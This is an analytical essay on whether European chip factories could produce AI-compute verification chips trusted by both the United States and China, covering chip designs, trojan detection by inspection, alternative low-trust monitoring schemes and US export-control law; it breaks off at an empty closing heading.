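# European Chip Factories as Hosts for Verification Chips Trusted by the United States and China

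## What is a verification chip, and what would a factory have to supply?

A verification chip is an electronic component in a data centre that lets one state check whether another state's AI computing follows an agreement between them. No treaty uses one yet. The idea comes from arms control, where governments have accepted limits more readily once they could see whether the other side was keeping them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives an example from the late Cold War, when new ways of checking missiles made more deals possible, eventually including the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

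Under an AI agreement between the United States and China, officials in each country would be reluctant to trust a verification chip made in the other. Europe also has chip factories, and neither government controls it. Whether one of those factories could make a chip that both sides would accept depends first on what the chip has to do.

Harack and colleagues call the state that shows its compliance the prover and the state that checks it the verifier. Under a two-sided agreement, each government is both. A verifier can spot new data centres by satellite and roughly estimate their size from their power supplies, but it cannot tell from outside what the machines are computing, so the prover has to cooperate. Harack and colleagues argue for attaching the checks to computing hardware, above all to AI accelerators, the specialised processors on which developers train and run large models. Inspectors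 can count and seal accelerators, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms in moments. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. One scheme they describe combines narrow-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have checked, where they can examine sensitive work without exposing it.

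### Three kinds of chip

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the most elaborate design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. This design places a secure "guarantee processor" beside the accelerator and a protective enclosure around the hardware. In the strongest version, the guarantee processor has direct access to the data flowing in and out of the accelerator, so it can count the operations in a training run, compare them with an agreed ceiling and report the result without revealing the model. For checks on past conduct, Petrie and Aarne think the enclosure only needs to show signs of tampering, so that nobody could open large numbers of devices unnoticed. For promises about future conduct, the enclosure must permanently disable the accelerator before an intruder reaches the keys or the rule-checking logic.

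European factories have a chance of making the guarantee processor if it is a separate chip rather than a block inside the accelerator's own silicon. A built-in block would come from the same factory as the accelerator, and the leading accelerators come from production lines more advanced than any in Europe. Petrie and Aarne also estimate that the new hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from the day an accelerator maker starts work, to displace the old in frontier development. A separate chip could be made in a different factory. It might plug into a spare expansion slot in the server or replace the controller on the network card. Petrie and Aarne note that such retrofitting may matter most for countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips, a description that fits China. However, an attacker can more easily detach a separate chip from the accelerator it monitors.

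A simpler device would sit on the network links between servers and record hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short string computed from data. Any change to the data almost certainly changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly recover the data from the hash. The prover would keep its traffic secret and later declare what job had produced it. The verifier would pick some intervals at random, and the two sides would re-run those parts of the declared job in a data centre they both trusted and compare the hashes. If a fraction *f* of the intervals hid undeclared work, a random sample of *n* intervals would miss all of it with a probability of about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1% of the intervals hid undeclared work and the verifier checked 300, that probability would be about 5%.

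*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes this kind of partial re-running among the ways to show that a data centre is not conducting a large training run, but calls the mutually trusted computers it requires "a tall order". AI computations also do not always repeat bit for bit, and one changed bit alters the hash, so the prover would have to run its jobs reproducibly from the start.

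A third device does little more than hold a secret key and sign reports with it. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a report came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. Scher and Thiergart describe how such a chip could prove its location. Servers around the world send it challenges, it signs the replies, and the delay limits how far it can be from each server. A reply that arrives within a millisecond cannot have come from more than 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The weak point is the key, because someone who extracted it could have another machine sign the replies from the approved site while the real chip worked elsewhere.

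A hardware root of trust is the part of a chip that holds its secret key, and the chip's other security claims depend on it. A guarantee processor and a traffic recorder need one too, since the verifier has to know which device produced a report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, mentions the open designs OpenTitan and Caliptra, which the flexHEG designers recommend as a starting point. American and Chinese engineers could both read such a design line by line, but they would still have to confirm that the factory had built it.

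None of this technology can be ordered yet. Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and finds that those most useful for checking treaties are the least mature. Ansari classes flexHEG as on-chip metering of computation, which "requires R&D", meaning that it is plausible but has no working prototype. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which no longer looks achievable. The delay at least leaves time to choose and prepare a factory.

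### From design to data centre

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A foundry is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, while an integrated device manufacturer uses its own fabs mainly to make chips it designs itself. Foundries are more natural hosts for a design that two governments have agreed on, because they already make chips for outside customers and give them a process design kit, the files needed to design a chip that a particular fab can make.

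Fabs also differ in their process nodes, manufacturing generations with names such as 130 nm and 28 nm, where a smaller number means denser circuits. A separate verification chip probably does not need the newest node, since makers of bank cards have put keys into chips on older nodes for decades. A traffic recorder or a guarantee processor needs a more advanced node than a bank card chip because it has to keep up with data-centre links that carry hundreds of gigabits a second. For those, around 28 nm or finer looks far more plausible than 130 nm. The fab must also offer memory that keeps keys or settings when the power is off. These are engineering judgements, as no agreed specification exists.

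The chip's reports are only as trustworthy as the people who made it. The fab performs only some of the production steps, and someone who controls the right step, there or elsewhere, could copy the chip's keys or add a hardware trojan, a hidden malicious change to its circuits.

| Step | Who performs it | What a dishonest insider could do |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit design | Chip designers, using the fab's process design kit and often ready-made blocks from other firms | Hide a trojan in the design files |
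| Mask making (masks are the plates that carry the pattern for each layer) | The fab's owner or a specialist supplier | Change the pattern after the designers have approved it |
| Wafer processing | **The fab** | Use different masks, alter selected transistors, make extra chips |
| Wafer testing | **Often the fab**, otherwise a test company | Read out secrets through the test connections |
| Packaging | Usually a separate plant, often in Asia | Substitute another chip |
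| Key loading | The chip's owner, or the fab or packaging plant on the owner's behalf | Keep a copy of the keys |
| Delivery and installation | Carriers and the data-centre operator | Swap genuine chips for doctored ones |

A chip with a European fab's name on it may therefore have gone through many of these steps at other sites. For a treaty, either the trusted site would have to carry out more of the steps than is commercially normal, or both states would have to monitor the other sites too.

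Very small changes could be enough to compromise a chip. Ansari describes one proposal in which each accelerator carries thousands of tiny security blocks that check licences for further use. The blocks keep their public keys in mask ROM, a memory whose contents are permanently set by the masks used to make the chip, and they get unpredictable numbers from a small generator on the chip. Someone who altered the mask could replace the public key and so decide whose licences the accelerator accepts. In a chip that signs reports, weakening the random-number generator would be just as useful to an attacker, because under common signature schemes predictable numbers let an outsider calculate the secret key from the signatures. Inspecting finished chips can catch some of these alterations but miss others.

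Key loading is a different problem, because copying a key leaves no trace on the chip. One remedy is for the chip to generate its own secret key when it is first powered on and never release it. The United States and China would then need only the matching public key, which would go on a register of genuine chips. This would prevent anyone from copying keys in transit, but the register would have to be very secure, because anyone who could add one false entry could pass off an ordinary computer as a verification chip. American and Chinese officials might sign each entry together, and they could do so outside the fab so that the fab would not have to handle the most sensitive job.

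### What "trusted by both" has to mean

A verification chip trusted by the United States and China must pass three separate tests. Each state must believe that the chip does only what the two have agreed, each must be able to obtain it, and neither can have the power to cut off the other's supply.

Trust in a verification chip is hard to establish because a government has different fears as prover and as verifier. The flexHEG design goals in Petrie and Aarne address both. They rule out backdoors for secret surveillance or control, which would worry a prover because a chip that reads the traffic of every accelerator in a country could be used to spy on that country, and a chip that can halt the accelerators could be used as a weapon. They also rule out deliberate security flaws that would let insiders bypass the checks, which would worry a verifier. A factory under Washington's influence would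 give Beijing both reasons for suspicion, and a factory under Beijing's influence would do the same for Washington. Trust doesn't require certainty, though. Ansari argues that the right standard is evidence of tampering, which nuclear inspectors also rely on, since no hardware can withstand every attack by a state.

Access depends on law and politics. Even if both governments were satisfied with a chip, an export rule could prevent the fab from shipping it to one of them.

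The fab would need to ensure continuity of supply after the agreement is signed, because data centres grow, parts fail, and engineers may find a flaw that requires a new version. If one state could stop deliveries, it could make the other's new data centres impossible to verify and then object that they were unverified. A stockpile would cover breakdowns but would be of little use after a redesign. The fab's own suppliers matter too, because a state could also stop deliveries by withholding the machines, software or materials the fab needs.

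Some designs instead have each state install its own chip, so they don't need a jointly trusted one. A European fab is worth the trouble only if those designs prove unworkable or too clumsy.

### How many wafers?

The quantities are modest. For a round wafer of diameter *d* and chips of area *S*, a common approximation for the number of whole chips is

πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a chip, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer with 50 mm² chips, this gives 1,413.7 − 94.2, or about 1,319 chips. If 85% of them work, each wafer yields about 1,120 good chips, so 10 million good chips require about 8,900 wafers. Over a year, that is about 740 wafers a month, while a large commercial fab starts tens of thousands a month.

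Chip size, yield and demand are all assumptions here. Doubling the chip's area to 100 mm² would raise the total to about 18,400 wafers. An older production line that uses 200 mm wafers would need about 20,800 of them for the original 50 mm² chip. Demand could just as easily be lower, since the figure of ten million chips assumes one per accelerator. If one chip could monitor a server with eight accelerators, the same fleet would need 1.25 million chips, or about 1,100 wafers.

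Cost looks manageable too. Petrie and Aarne guess that operators would typically tolerate a cost increase of 1–2%, and as much as 20% with high-level backing. On an accelerator priced at $30,000 (again an assumption), 1% is $300, which should pay for a small chip on an older node and leave some money for a slow production line watched by foreign observers. A particular fab may lack the right process or the room, but production volume is unlikely to rule Europe out.

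### Proposals and diplomacy in late 2026

No published proposal appears to name a European fab for this role, so any judgement about which would suit has to rest on what each fab can make, who owns it, which laws bind it and how the governments concerned have behaved before.

Washington and Beijing do not yet need a verification chip, because their talks on AI have not committed either side to a limit that a chip could check. They agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). The first dialogue took place in September, as part of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, they agreed to set up a standing dialogue and a channel for AI-related incidents, with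 another round due in November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to include sharing methods for testing AI models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

President Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work in practice. But the two presidents were divided on global AI governance (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026), and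 in the same week the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The military understanding would be a poor first use for a verification chip. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still only "limited" after five years of serious work, partly because weapons move about and armed forces closely guard how they work. A chip in a data centre could help check compliance with a limit on training runs, or with a rule about which models may run there. The United States and China have not announced any such agreement.

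## Can inspection make up for distrust of the factory?

Harack and colleagues think nobody can confirm that a finished advanced chip matches its agreed design, so it matters to the United States and China who makes it. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and no known technique can image them all without destroying the chip. Destroying a chip shows only what was in that one, because there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical. Harack and colleagues conclude that rival states could verify advanced chips only by building them cooperatively. Inspection is more promising for a simple chip on a much older node, because laboratories can reliably image a single layer of large features. The boundary between these two cases is unknown, and Harack and colleagues call for research on it. The nodes that matter most for a European verification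 chip, from about 130 nm down to 28 nm, lie somewhere in between.

### What a microscope can find

Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, measured how well inspection works in part of that range. They compared four chips, at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm, with their design files. Digital chips consist largely of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each carry out a logical operation and that the designer picks from a library written for the fab's process. For each chip, a "red team" introduced ten discrepancies: four added cells and six cells swapped for different ones. The team changed the design files because it could not alter finished chips, as Ruhr University Bochum explained in *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). The "blue team" did not know what to look for or where. It milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed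 the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope, and used software to compare the picture of every cell with the cell listed in the file.

| Node | Cells on the chip | Altered cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 53 hours |
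| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 discrepancies among 3.4 million cells. All three misses were swapped cells on the 28 nm chip. About one cell in 4,000 on that chip raised a false alarm, few enough for people to check by eye. Dust caused some of the errors, since a single speck can hide a whole row of cells at 28 nm. The researchers expected a clean room and a microscope designed for chips to improve the result.

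Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reexamined the same images to test whether poor image quality was to blame. Their better method of comparison found all 40 discrepancies and raised fewer false alarms at every node except 65 nm. But image quality was only part of the problem. Each of the four cell libraries contained a few cells that do different jobs but look the same, or almost the same, in such images. The 28 nm library had the most. Sharper images would not solve this, but the designer can leave out the lookalike cells, so that any found on the finished chip would stand out. On a 28 nm test design, the penalty in area, speed and power was less than 0.05%. Dorschel and colleagues recommend analysing a library before choosing it, which American and Chinese engineers could do together for each European fab on their list.

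Both studies assume that the design is honest, and both examine only the lowest layer of the chip. Dorschel and colleagues also exclude changes to the manufacturing process, some of which would not show up in ordinary images. More specialised microscopy can reveal some of these changes, but applying it evenly to a whole chip would be expensive. Dorschel and colleagues concede that there is no practical defence against a fab that can do anything it likes. Designers also cannot rely on a clever layout to prevent tampering. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 designers tried to close every gap in 7 nm designs, and even the best layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses.

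Time also limits inspection. The blue team photographed areas of only 1 to 2 mm². At the speed the team reached on the 28 nm chip, one microscope running continuously would need about 78 days to photograph a 50 mm² verification chip. Faster machines would shorten this, and two governments could afford many of them. Still, full inspection is practical for dozens of chips but difficult for hundreds.

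### How many chips would inspectors have to destroy?

Since inspection ruins the chip, the two states would have to infer the state of the chips they use from the ones they destroy. The calculation is the one for spot checks on a traffic recorder, turned round to give the chance of a find. If a fraction *f* of all chips carries an alteration and inspectors destroy *n* at random, that chance is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

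If 1% of the chips are altered, destroying 300 gives a 95% chance that at least one of them is an altered chip. If one in 10,000 is altered, destroying 300 gives only a 3% chance, and inspectors would need about 30,000 chips for a 95% chance. The silicon would be cheap enough, because 30,000 chips come from about 27 wafers on the assumptions used earlier. The obstacle would be microscope time. At the blue team's speed, one microscope would need more than 60 years to inspect even 300 chips of 50 mm².

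The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they open. If they recognised only seven in ten, the 95% chance of finding at least one would fall to 88%. If their method could not reveal the alteration, they would find nothing however many chips they destroyed.

Whether a rare alteration matters depends on what one bad chip can do. Suppose ten million chips each monitor one accelerator, and a government wants to hide a large training run. If 1% of the chips are bad, the government can hide 100,000 accelerators, but inspecting a sample of 300 chips will probably expose the cheating. If one in 10,000 is bad, it can hide only 1,000 accelerators, which is a small number for frontier training. Sampling therefore works reasonably well against cheating that needs many bad chips.

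Inspecting a sample of chips does not work where a single altered chip could do serious damage. Harack and colleagues give the example of AI chips that exchange unencrypted data inside a shared security boundary, where one altered device could give an outsider access to large amounts of sensitive data. A chip that signs the reports for a whole data centre would be as dangerous, because anyone with a copy of its key could sign false reports about anything that happened there. Designers can reduce the danger by limiting the data each chip can access and the reports it can sign. A recorder that handles one network link and can send out only hashes is a much less attractive target than a guarantee processor with access to everything an accelerator does.

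### Supervising production

Inspectors in the fab could make sampling far more effective. A change in the masks recurs on every wafer, so alterations can be rare only if some chips go through a different process from the rest. One mask typically has room for about a dozen copies of a 50 mm² chip, and the lithography machine prints the same dozen repeatedly across the wafer. If both states knew that a single set of masks had produced the whole run, they could check for mask changes by examining, and so destroying, one chip from each position. Ten microscopes working at the blue team's speed would finish in about three months. The states would still want to examine a few chips from other wafers, in case someone had treated one batch differently.

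To establish this, engineers from both countries would compare the masks with the agreed design, seal them in their carriers and allow the fab to open them only under joint supervision. Masks are easier to inspect than chips, since their patterns are usually four times larger than the printed result and inspection does not destroy them. But the fab would have reason to object, because fabs distort the patterns on their masks to make the features print correctly, and these corrections are valuable know-how. The masks also need cleaning and occasional repair, so they could not stay sealed for the whole production run. There seems to be no published scheme for sealing masks under a treaty, and this one is inferred from how fabs work.

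Stationing foreign inspectors would raise stronger objections. Harack and colleagues point out that the leading foundries and chip designers owe their lead partly to trade secrets, and that their home governments would treat exposure as an economic and even a military risk. They expect intense resistance unless someone finds a way to monitor production without revealing those secrets. This worry is smaller at older nodes, because foundries have made 28 nm chips in volume since about 2011 and Chinese foundries have their own 28 nm lines. But a European fab would still want to protect its recipes and yields, and it owes confidentiality to the other customers whose wafers pass through the same machines.

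As a compromise, inspectors could watch the movement of goods but be kept away from the machine settings. They could record which masks enter the production area and count the wafers started, finished and scrapped. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American inspectors similarly used equipment at a Soviet plant to confirm that the missiles leaving it were permitted ones. Development of that equipment had begun years before the treaty. In a fab, this kind of accounting would catch extra chips and substituted masks, but not a dishonest change to a process step. It would be easiest if the fab made all the treaty chips in a few supervised batches, which the modest quantities would allow.

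The cheapest safeguard is to let both states choose the chips for destruction after the fab has delivered them, so that nobody at the fab can prepare clean samples. If the two states feared a rigged draw, each could pick a secret number, publish its hash, and reveal the number only after both hashes were public. The two numbers together would determine which serial numbers were drawn, and neither state could steer the result. Drawing from packaged chips would be best, because the sample would then also cover substitutions at the packaging plant. The fab would give away little by allowing the inspection, because any customer can put a chip under a microscope. To judge the microscope images, however, the inspectors need the layout of the cells, which most fabs disclose only under a confidentiality agreement. A few fabs have published open process design kits and would have less to lose.

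The two states could also order the same design from two fabs and install the chips in pairs. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, recommends a similar arrangement for network monitors, in which several minimal devices from separate supply chains compute the same hashes so that their outputs can be compared. An attacker would have to corrupt both chips in the same way to falsify a report. The comparison would work without inspectors entering either fab, so it would pose little risk to trade secrets, and the second fab would keep deliveries going if the first one stopped.

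Pairing also has drawbacks. It protects the verifier against false reports but does little for a prover who fears espionage, because either chip could leak data on its own and pairing adds a second chip. The fabs would use different cell libraries, so engineers could not check one chip's images against the other's. Two European fabs would also probably depend on much the same design software and lithography machines, so one flaw could affect both.

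Together, these measures could give fairly strong evidence about a small chip at 40 nm or above, and somewhat weaker evidence at 28 nm. The most valuable combination seems to be sealed masks, a wafer count and a joint random draw, because it addresses rare alterations while exposing less than full access to the fab would. It does not fully cover changes to the process itself, so for those both states would have to rely partly on the fab's reputation.

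### Thirty years of work on nuclear warheads

Nuclear arms control has faced this problem for longer, with discouraging results. Before a warhead is dismantled under a treaty, inspectors would want to confirm from its radiation that it is genuine, but the measurements would reveal secrets of its design. Researchers have therefore tried to build an "information barrier", a device that takes the measurement but displays only a pass or a fail. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, describe what each side needs from it. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the host has not hidden a switch in it that fakes a pass. A prover and a verifier have the same concerns about a verification chip.

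Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States began work on one of the earliest systems, CIVET, in the late 1980s. American researchers then developed a system with five computers for the Trilateral Initiative, a joint effort of Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Sandia National Laboratories built another, TRIS, which compared each object with a stored measurement of a warhead already accepted as genuine. Britain and Norway started a project in 2007, the first to pair a nuclear state with a non-nuclear one, and published its circuit diagrams and software. Most of these teams wanted a simple device, but nearly all ended up with complicated hardware or software, often with proprietary parts. Kütt and Glaser found that after about thirty years of work, nobody had demonstrated a system that would satisfy both host and inspector.

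Kütt and Glaser's own idea was to use a processor too old to be suspect. They built a prototype around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has about 4,200 transistors, all of which enthusiasts have mapped from photographs. Kütt and Glaser argue that nobody at the time would have planted a flaw to defeat an inspection system that did not yet exist, and that such a weak processor leaves little room for hidden functions. The prototype sorted the radiation into twelve energy bands, compared them with a reference and detected subtle differences within two to three minutes. Its spectra were essentially as good as those from a modern detector system. The tests showed that old electronics can do the job, but they used a mock-up with small laboratory sources rather than a real warhead, and they did not establish whether two governments would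 accept such a system.

This trick is hard to use in data centres. The 6502 in the prototype runs at 1 MHz and can move at most one byte per cycle, or a million bytes a second, while a 100-gigabit-per-second link carries 12,500 times as much. The 6502 could probably sign a report, very slowly, but nothing in it would stop an intruder from reading the key. A European fab could not solve this by making old designs again, because a chip made today for a treaty would not have been made before anyone had a reason to tamper with it. The closest modern equivalent would be to buy chips that a European company had already made, and perhaps had certified, for ordinary customers before the negotiations began. This would work better for a simple signing chip than for a traffic recorder, which would need a new design.

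### Could each state use its own chips instead?

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, sees the nuclear record as a warning. Cankaya urges researchers to give low priority to general-purpose processors and AI accelerators that two rivals could both trust. In the alternative design, each state relies on processors it made itself, and its rival checks all their output.

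The verifier first installs its own taps on the cables that connect the prover's AI servers to the outside world. Each tap records traffic and is supposed to send the verifier only hashes. The prover has no reason to trust this, so the tap's outgoing fibre runs through a passive optical splitter, which in its simplest form is made of glass fibres fused together so that the light divides between them. The splitter gives the prover an exact copy of what the tap sends. The prover then recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic and compares them with the copy.

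A malicious tap might still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of the light. To prevent this, the prover's equipment converts the signal to electrical form and back to light before it leaves the building, changing its timing in the process. But the prover could then tamper with the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the verifier's tap, which checks that nothing has changed. Both sides need to trust only the splitters and similar optical parts, which contain no logic and which either side can examine under a microscope. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) develops the tap as a separate device, intended to make it infeasible to smuggle the results of undisclosed work out through the tapped cables.

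As with the traffic recorder, the two sides later re-run randomly chosen parts of the work. Cankaya would do this on three small, isolated computer clusters in the prover's building, so the two sides would not need a jointly trusted data centre. The prover trusts one cluster, the verifier another and a third party the last. A verdict is released only if all three agree. Each side can do the heavy computing on accelerators it distrusts, because a small trusted processor gives the accelerator the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed answer. The accelerator can then match that answer only by doing the work.

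Cankaya would treat every digital chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the state relying on it had made it at home. Under that rule, neither the United States nor China would trust a European chip, which is a serious challenge to the idea of a European verification chip. Cankaya also expects that engineers could build most of the design from existing components and deploy it in weeks or months, while new accelerators with built-in checks would take years.

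But this approach moves much of the burden from the factory to the data centre. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* acknowledges that the taps are useless if data can get around them. The two states would have to watch the doors, cabling and perimeter of every monitored site, and guard against hidden signals sent by radio, sound or power lines. Cankaya thinks it realistic to hold such leaks below a few kilobits a second but does not expect to eliminate them. A jointly trusted chip would also need some guarding, though a good protective enclosure could do part of that work.

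The isolated computers may be harder to accept. The verifier's machines would handle the prover's model weights and customer data inside the prover's building, where, according to Cankaya, even a few leaked bits could matter. A machine could leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer to block the verdict, so the two states would have to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate. A security agency might well refuse to let a rival's processors near its country's most valuable models, however good the splitters were.

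Hardening the signal processors in optical equipment to the standard of even one country's security agencies also takes years and expensive infrastructure, as Cankaya concedes. The system is still a working draft, and no one has yet built one of its central parts, a filter for hidden signals with its logic fixed in hardware. The system can also reveal a breach only after it happens, so negotiators who wanted hardware that stops a forbidden computation would still need something like the guarantee processor.

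For a first agreement that only requires a record of what data centres have done, Cankaya's approach nevertheless looks more attainable than a chip that both states trust completely. Cankaya does not say who the third party should be, but a European institution is a natural candidate. A European fab would then have the smaller job of making the small trusted processors for that institution's cluster. Cankaya wants the three clusters to use independently sourced components and share little code, so that no single flaw defeats them all. A separate European supply chain would help with that. If the American and Chinese machines disagreed, the third result would also help investigators decide where to look first.

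This job would require less trust in the fab than the original one. The third cluster could not release a verdict on its own, and anything it sent out would pass through the same comparison and splitters as the other clusters' output. A thousand data centres with 100 such chips each would need only 100,000 chips, or about 90 wafers. The same fab might also supply countries that joined the agreement later and had no fabs of their own. The larger task of putting a chip beside every accelerator or on every network link would become necessary again if either government refused to admit the other's processors, or if the two wanted to enforce a limit and not just check it.

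## What could Washington forbid, and what would it demand?

Even if a European fab only supplied chips for a third party's computers, some of those chips would end up in Chinese data centres, where American export law could still apply to them. The United States controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, through the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations. Since 2020 the department has extended these rules to a growing range of foreign-made chips bound for China. Rules that one state uses to restrict exports from another are called extraterritorial controls.

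American officials might allow verification chips to be shipped to China and still refuse to rely on the chips' reports.

### A 28 nm chip on its way from Germany to China

Suppose a German fab makes a small 28 nm chip that hashes traffic and signs reports, and the operator of a Chinese data centre orders 10,000 of them. The US Commerce Department has authority over these chips only if they contain American content or were made with American technology. The table applies the main rules to this order, using 2025 thresholds.

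| Rule | What brings a chip under it | Effect on the German chip |
|---|---|---|
| US content | Controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value | Almost certainly none |
| Foreign direct product rule, advanced computing | Very high computing performance | None |
| Foreign direct product rule, listed companies | Huawei or certain other listed companies buy the chip or make the equipment it goes into | Licence needed at any node |
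| Foreign direct product rule, supercomputers | Use in a very powerful computer in China | Licence probably needed for large AI data centres |
| Encryption controls | Cryptography that keeps data secret | None if the chip only hashes and signs |
| Limits on US persons | Americans help to make advanced chips in China, or help certain military and intelligence users | None for a civilian data centre |

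The content rule is the easiest to satisfy. For a physical product, it counts American components and any American software delivered with them, and only if they would themselves need a licence for China. It does not count the machines in the fab or, generally, licensed circuit designs, because the regulations treat know-how separately from parts. If the chip sold for $20 and carried American software worth $3, the American share would be at most 15%.

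Military technology is the exception, because American arms-export rules apply however small the American share of a product is, and they bar almost all sales to China. A single circuit block developed for an American weapon could therefore make the whole chip impossible to deliver there. An open design such as OpenTitan is a safer starting point, since published designs generally fall outside the export rules.

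The foreign direct product rule is harder to escape. It can apply to a foreign-made item if certain American technology or software directly produced it, or if the factory relies on major equipment that is a product of such technology. Nearly every chip factory meets this condition. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply machines that a German fab could hardly replace, and most chip designers use software from the American companies Synopsys or Cadence. But each version of the rule also requires a further condition about the item, the buyer or the use.

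The version for advanced computing covers powerful AI processors, and a small security chip is far below its thresholds. In January 2025 the Commerce Department told foundries to presume, without evidence to the contrary such as a transistor count below 30 billion, that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nm or below was a restricted AI processor. A 28 nm chip falls outside this presumption. Even at 16 nm, a 50 mm² verification chip would have only one or two billion transistors, so moving to a finer node would mean more paperwork but probably not a ban.

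The node makes no difference under the version for listed companies. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that exporters may not supply without a licence. An ordinary entry covers only goods already under American jurisdiction, so it would not by itself stop the German chip. But some entries carry a footnote that extends that jurisdiction to foreign-made goods. Huawei and many of its affiliates have had one since 2020. The department later applied a similar footnote to the server maker Sugon and the AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads, among others.

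This rule could block a large part of any verification scheme. Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, and the rule probably covers a chip fitted into a Huawei server even if the server's operator is not on the list. The rule applies only when the seller knows, or has reason to know, where the chip is going, but the fab could hardly claim not to know under an agreement that registered every chip and every monitored site.

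The supercomputer version may be broader still. It covers computers in China that can perform at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations a second) at double precision, or 200 at single precision, in a space of about 400 server racks. About 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators reach either figure, and a frontier training cluster has many times more. The rule also covers parts for such a machine and items used to operate or maintain it. Lawyers might argue about whether that includes a traffic recorder in its own box on a cable, but a cautious fab would assume that it needed a licence. A European fab would therefore be least free to supply the data centres that matter most to an AI agreement.

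Encryption controls are easier to design around. They apply to cryptography that keeps data confidential and exclude functions that only authenticate data, check its integrity or sign it. A signing chip or a traffic recorder could therefore avoid them. A guarantee processor that encrypted its connections would probably be covered. An older version of the foreign direct product rule might then apply to it if its design used controlled American technology. A standing exception covers many commercial encryption products, but it does not extend to buyers on the Entity List.

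The limits on US persons apply to American citizens, permanent residents and companies wherever they work. In chipmaking, they mainly restrict help with advanced production inside China, so American engineers could work on a 28 nm chip in Germany.

Letting Chinese inspectors into the fab could also require a licence, because under the regulations, showing controlled American technology to a Chinese national can count as exporting it to China, even in Dresden. The fab might need one if inspectors read the settings of American machines. Inspectors who only counted wafers and checked the seals on masks would probably see nothing controlled, which is another reason to prefer the limited supervision described earlier.

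### The 50% rule and its short reprieves

For six weeks in the autumn of 2025, the Entity List applied much more broadly than it does now. A rule issued that September extended export restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed parties, directly or indirectly, alone or together (Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). A Chinese data-centre operator owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another would have faced the same restrictions, even if neither shareholder controlled it.

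This would require a European fab to investigate the buyer's shareholders for each delivery. The wider jurisdiction that applies to companies such as Huawei would also cover businesses they own. If the buyer's ownership changed after an agreement came into force, the next delivery could be unlawful, even though the data centre, its machines and the chips had not changed.

The Commerce Department suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal with China. During a suspension, the restrictions apply only to the listed entities and addresses, according to the law firm Fenwick. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, extended it only until January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). China responded by extending the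 suspension of its own ban on dual-use exports to 16 U.S. entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) places both extensions within continuing trade talks.

The rule has become a bargaining tool, and two months is far too short a planning horizon for a fab that must supply replacement chips for years. The fab might also get little warning of a change. The Bureau of Industry and Security filed its extension on November 5, four days before the extension took effect, and cited a law that lets the bureau change the rules without first inviting comments. That change was a reprieve, but the bureau could tighten the rules in the same way.

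### Could the United States promise not to interfere?

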